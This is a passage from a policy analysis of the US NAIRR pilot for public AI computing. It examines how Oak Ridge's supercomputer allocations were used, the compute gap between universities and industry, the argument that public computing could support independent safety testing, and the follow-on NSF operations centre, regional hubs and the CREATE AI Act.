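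Pei Zhang's award was for MATEY, a model of turbulence that other scientists could adapt to their own problems. Amir Ziabari's was for DiffusiveINR, which reconstructs three-dimensional images from incomplete scans. It combines two techniques, one that produces an image by gradually removing noise and one that represents an object as a smooth mathematical function instead of a grid of points.

Most of these scientists already had access to Frontier, one of the fastest computers in the world. OLCF's records for 2024 list Frontier projects under the names of Wang, Lunga and Zhang. Zhang's project, on foundation models for physical systems, used 49,593 node-hours, more than twice its award. A weather and climate project led by Aristeidis Tsaris, who also works on ORBIT, was awarded 20,000 node-hours and used 1.9 million. That is about 385 times as many as the seven probable NAIRR projects used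 on Summit, and Frontier's nodes are faster. The laboratory also paid for the five NAIRR projects from its own research funds.

A scientist with time on Frontier can have sensible reasons to want more elsewhere. Frontier uses AMD GPUs, while developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips first. Fine-tuning and testing a model also take many small runs, and Frontier's queue favours very large ones. The awards were within the pilot's rules, and the resulting models may be useful to many people outside Oak Ridge.

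These awards, however, provide little evidence of whether the pilot reached researchers who had no other route to large-scale computing. The Summit projects were a better test, and some of those teams had help from inside the laboratory. Vanderbilt's team included Oak Ridge researchers, and Lake-GPT's included Arka Daw, a former student of Karpatne's who had become a fellow there. Both teams still left almost all their computing time unused.

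## The pilot as an argument for public AI computing

In September 2026 NSF said the pilot had proved "both the demand for and the impact of" a shared national system of AI resources. Supporters of the NAIRR needed that claim to complete an argument they had been making for years. They say that university researchers lack the computing power much AI research requires, and that companies neglect some valuable work, above all independent testing and safety research. They argue that the government can supply computers for that work, and that the pilot proves researchers want them and agencies can deliver them.

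The NAIRR Task Force based its 2023 plan on the gap in computing power. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) made the wider case on behalf of the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and industrial laboratories. The claim about the pilot comes mainly from NSF. The evidence is strong for the gap but weakens with each later step of the argument.

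### Who has the computing power

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured the gap using 650 notable AI models. They selected the quarter that used the most computing for their time and recorded who built each one. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, company-only teams built about 81%. The study excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, because including them would have skewed the sample towards companies.

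Newer figures show no recovery. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI found none from universities. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites a Stanford University figure of more than 90% for 2025. Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, which is more useful here because it measures access to computing. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, fewer than one Summit node had, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

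Money only partly explains academics' small share of large models. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities employ few engineers who can run large clusters, and that academics pursue a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing. Their small share could therefore partly reflect choice. But Gil and Jha report that many academics have resigned themselves to projects that fit the machines they have. They write that papers on new ways to prompt a model dominate the academic literature because that work needs only paid access to a company's system. If Gil and Jha are right, academics' current research is a poor guide to what they would do with more computing.

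It is also unclear how much better the research would be. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers that used more computing tended to collect more citations, but the amount of computing did not differ strongly between universities and companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences. Neither study could count projects that were never started for lack of GPUs, but both give reason to doubt that more hardware will reliably produce more important research.

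### Testing and safety research

Besiroglu and colleagues explain why companies might test their own models too little. Customers understand the risks poorly, so they do not reward a safer product as they would a cheaper one. Regulators have the same difficulty when writing rules. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society at large. The first company to release a product may also gain more than the most careful one. They concede that companies also profit from finding flaws, because a model with fewer of them is worth more.

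University researchers are freer than industry researchers to publish criticism, and they share more of their work. From 94 conference papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an all-academic team released its code about 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for an all-industry team. The sample is small, but the difference is large and fits the two groups' incentives.

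Taufer and colleagues add that large companies have little reason to give resources to potential competitors. They also note that 71% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011, which leaves fewer people outside the companies to do the checking. Many of the association's members would benefit from the spending it recommends, and NSF helped to fund the paper. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make the argument wrong.

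More computing for universities would not automatically lead to more scrutiny of AI. The pilot gave first priority to trustworthy AI, yet most of the identifiable Summit awards went to projects on other subjects, such as lakes, weather and clinical notes. Vanderbilt's work on protecting medical scans was the clearest exception. Agencies that want safety research have to reserve computing for it, as Besiroglu and colleagues recommend, or pay people to do it.

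Researchers also need access to the models. With enough GPUs, a university team can train its own model or examine the internals of one whose developer has published its parameters. But more computing time won't let the team examine a model that a company keeps private. Besiroglu and colleagues propose structured access, in which a company lets outside researchers work with a private model under agreed controls. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, how far they may modify the model and who is responsible for preventing misuse. The study suggests that the NAIRR could write standard terms. This would cost much less than another supercomputer and might do more for independent testing.

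### The objection from scale

Taufer and colleagues argue that the government "obviously cannot, and should not" compete with private industry, and should support work that companies cannot or will not do. This is their reply to critics who may conclude that public computing is pointless because companies are so far ahead.

Oak Ridge had already provided a good example of public AI computing before the pilot. An academically led team used its supercomputers to train ProtT5-XXL, a model that learned patterns in protein sequences. It was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data, without people labelling the examples) that Besiroglu and colleagues found from such a team. Training it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the largest industry model. A scientific model can be useful at that size because it does not have to compete with a general chatbot.

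The reply is weaker for safety research. Gil and Jha warn that small models may not represent large ones, so a researcher studying how the most capable systems store knowledge or acquire abilities may learn little from a model a hundred times smaller. Biologists and climate scientists can do a great deal with moderate resources, but people studying the risks of the newest models need either far more computing or cooperation from the companies that build them.

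### Public machines and company credits

The best evidence on how the form of support affects research comes from *Open Science, Closed Models*, in which Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models. They used language models to identify the funding in each paper's acknowledgements and to judge whether the researchers had only mentioned a model, used it unchanged or built on it. Papers with cloud or software credits from companies relied more on closed models, which researchers can reach only through the developer's service. Papers with donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to build on a model and to choose one that anyone can download.

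Two problems limit how far this result supports public supercomputers. First, Trišović and Sivaloganathan describe associations, and researchers may apply for whatever suits a project they have already planned, such as a supercomputer to modify a model or credits to query one. Second, the study groups hardware donated by companies with supercomputer time, so its result favours direct control of a machine, whoever owns it. Private funding in general was associated with more model-building.

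The NAIRR pilot offered both kinds of support, with contributions from more than 25 private partners. Company gifts let NSF offer newer equipment than it could afford, though they still required some public spending. Bruch (2024) reports that NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to support pilot projects using Nvidia's cloud platform. Most universities would struggle to buy the same service commercially. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes public cloud computing as good enough for leading research but "prohibitively expensive".

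A programme that depends on gifts also has to accept the donors' timing and choice of equipment. This applies to gifts from agencies as well as companies, since Summit came with old chips and a fixed shutdown date. Taufer and colleagues similarly warn that a one-time purchase of chips could leave the resource "plentiful but obsolete" without continuing money for replacements, support staff and training.

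Free computing does not reach everyone equally either. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the American institutions with the most research activity, accounted for about 71% of users of NSF's shared national computers from 2014 to 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time. Gil and Jha found that many AI researchers did not know what was available, and that smaller institutions usually lacked people who could help researchers use it.

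Applicants to the pilot also needed other money for salaries, since 100,000 free node-hours are of little use to a professor who cannot pay a student. That money has become harder to get. According to Allen and Taufer, NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

### What the pilot shows about demand

The first call provides the clearest figures on unmet demand. Reviewers endorsed 50 of the more than 150 requests and the pilot accepted 35, so it turned away about 15 good projects for lack of resources. The other hundred or so requests show interest, but some interest is expected when computing is free and the application is only three pages long.

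The pilot has since grown to more than 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students", according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years. A programme could not reach that size without real interest from universities. The pilot is still far smaller than the task force's plan, which would have given 50,000 people about 1,000 hours each at the start.

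These totals do not separate newcomers from people who already had access to similar machines. NSF's ACCESS programme, which also allocates time on national research computers, has served more than 2,000 institutions. Some pilot teams may have gained better equipment or a simpler application process, but nothing they could not have found elsewhere. NSF claims only that the pilot enabled work that "may have been difficult or impossible" otherwise. The Lake-GPT team, for example, managed without its Summit time.

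An award is also weak evidence of use. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, including the NAIRR pilot, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda, a chemist, also followed an award of 25 seats on a company's AI service at one US university. The university required approval even for free software, and 18 days after approval was requested, its computing office had sent only an automatic receipt. The company could still count those seats as access provided, though a single case cannot show how common such delays are.

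Lavinda recommends that programmes publish the share of awards that are used, the time until first use and whether use continues. On Summit, only four of the seven probable NAIRR projects recorded any use, and one of them used two node-hours. Demand for the pilot may well have been strong while demand for Summit was weak, but checking this would require the same figures for every machine.

### DOE's supercomputers as a base

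A national AI resource must serve many people with moderate needs and a few with very large ones. DOE's biggest machines suit the few with very large needs. Gil and Jha observe that supercomputing centres tend to judge AI by its total consumption, so the centres think first of enormous training runs. But students do much of academic AI research as a series of small, publishable projects, and getting approval and adapting software can take them longer than the experiment.

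Software is another difficulty. A supercomputing centre normally installs a tested set of programs and updates it slowly so that existing simulations keep working. AI researchers want the latest versions and often need to change the underlying software themselves.

DOE could change some of this, for example by reserving nodes for small jobs or accepting shorter applications from people who need only a few GPUs. But it buys these machines for simulation and its own scientific missions, so fusion and climate projects cannot use the nodes it sets aside for general AI research. Summit avoided that conflict in 2024 only because OLCF had already expected to retire it. DOE's machines make sense as the top tier of a national resource where most users work on smaller, more flexible systems.

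DOE's own AI plans are tied even more closely to its missions. Its proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology programme (FASST) would have supported research on scientific and national security problems the department considers important, whereas researchers propose the questions in the NAIRR. Taufer and colleagues regarded the two as complementary and wanted Congress to fund both, but in 2025 neither had full authorisation or funding.

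The Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI, has since brought DOE much larger sums. In March 2026 the department opened a $293 million competition under it, more than eight times what NSF later awarded for the NAIRR's operations centre. University researchers can take part, but an academic with a new idea and four GPUs is not well placed to do so. The first deadline came about six weeks after the opening, and Allen and Taufer warn that such terms may favour institutions with established partnerships and enough administrative staff.

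In October 2025, DOE and the chipmaker AMD also announced two new systems for Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, with AI as a main purpose. Neither was in the pilot's catalogue in January 2026. Academics could compete for time on Frontier through OLCF's ordinary routes, as they could before the pilot.

### What followed

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but NSF kept it going and began to turn it into a lasting programme. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data, train users and take over suitable functions from the pilot. They will also look for obstacles that keep researchers from using these resources. Summit's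 record suggests that this work is badly needed.

The operations centre is the clearest consequence of the pilot, which created the service for it to take over. When NSF invited proposals in 2025, it described the centre as a first step from the pilot to a sustainable national programme, although the task force had already recommended an operating body in 2023.

The funding is also much less than the task force wanted. The task force budgeted $370 million over six years for the operating body, or about $62 million a year. The new centre will receive about $7 million a year, roughly a ninth as much. This pays for coordination and services, and the computers come from elsewhere.

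A month earlier NSF had opened a $100 million competition for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which universities, governments, companies and philanthropies would work together to expand access to computing. Granted's guide for applicants, *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026), estimates that there will be about ten awards and reports that the money "pays for people, not GPUs". The partners would have to find much of the hardware themselves, although NSF does not formally require cost sharing. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

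The hubs are harder to credit to the pilot. NSF presents them as a response to a July 2026 report by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Although the operations centre will coordinate with the hubs, and the pilot may have influenced officials, the timing alone does not show that it did.

The centre and the hubs total $135 million, about 5% of the task force's $2.6 billion. This comparison leaves out other public spending that will help NAIRR users, including NSF's $83 million for national data systems and the large computing facility it is funding in Texas. Even so, the new programmes do not cover most of the $2.25 billion that the task force wanted for computers, data and related resources.

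A permanent NAIRR would also need a firmer legal basis. The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law and, FedScoop reports, offer structured access to AI as well as computing. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in July 2023, six months before the pilot began, so the pilot cannot have inspired it. The House Science Committee approved the current version 29–0 in June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR resources work together. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A companion bill has been before the Senate since April. Even if both chambers pass the Act, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.
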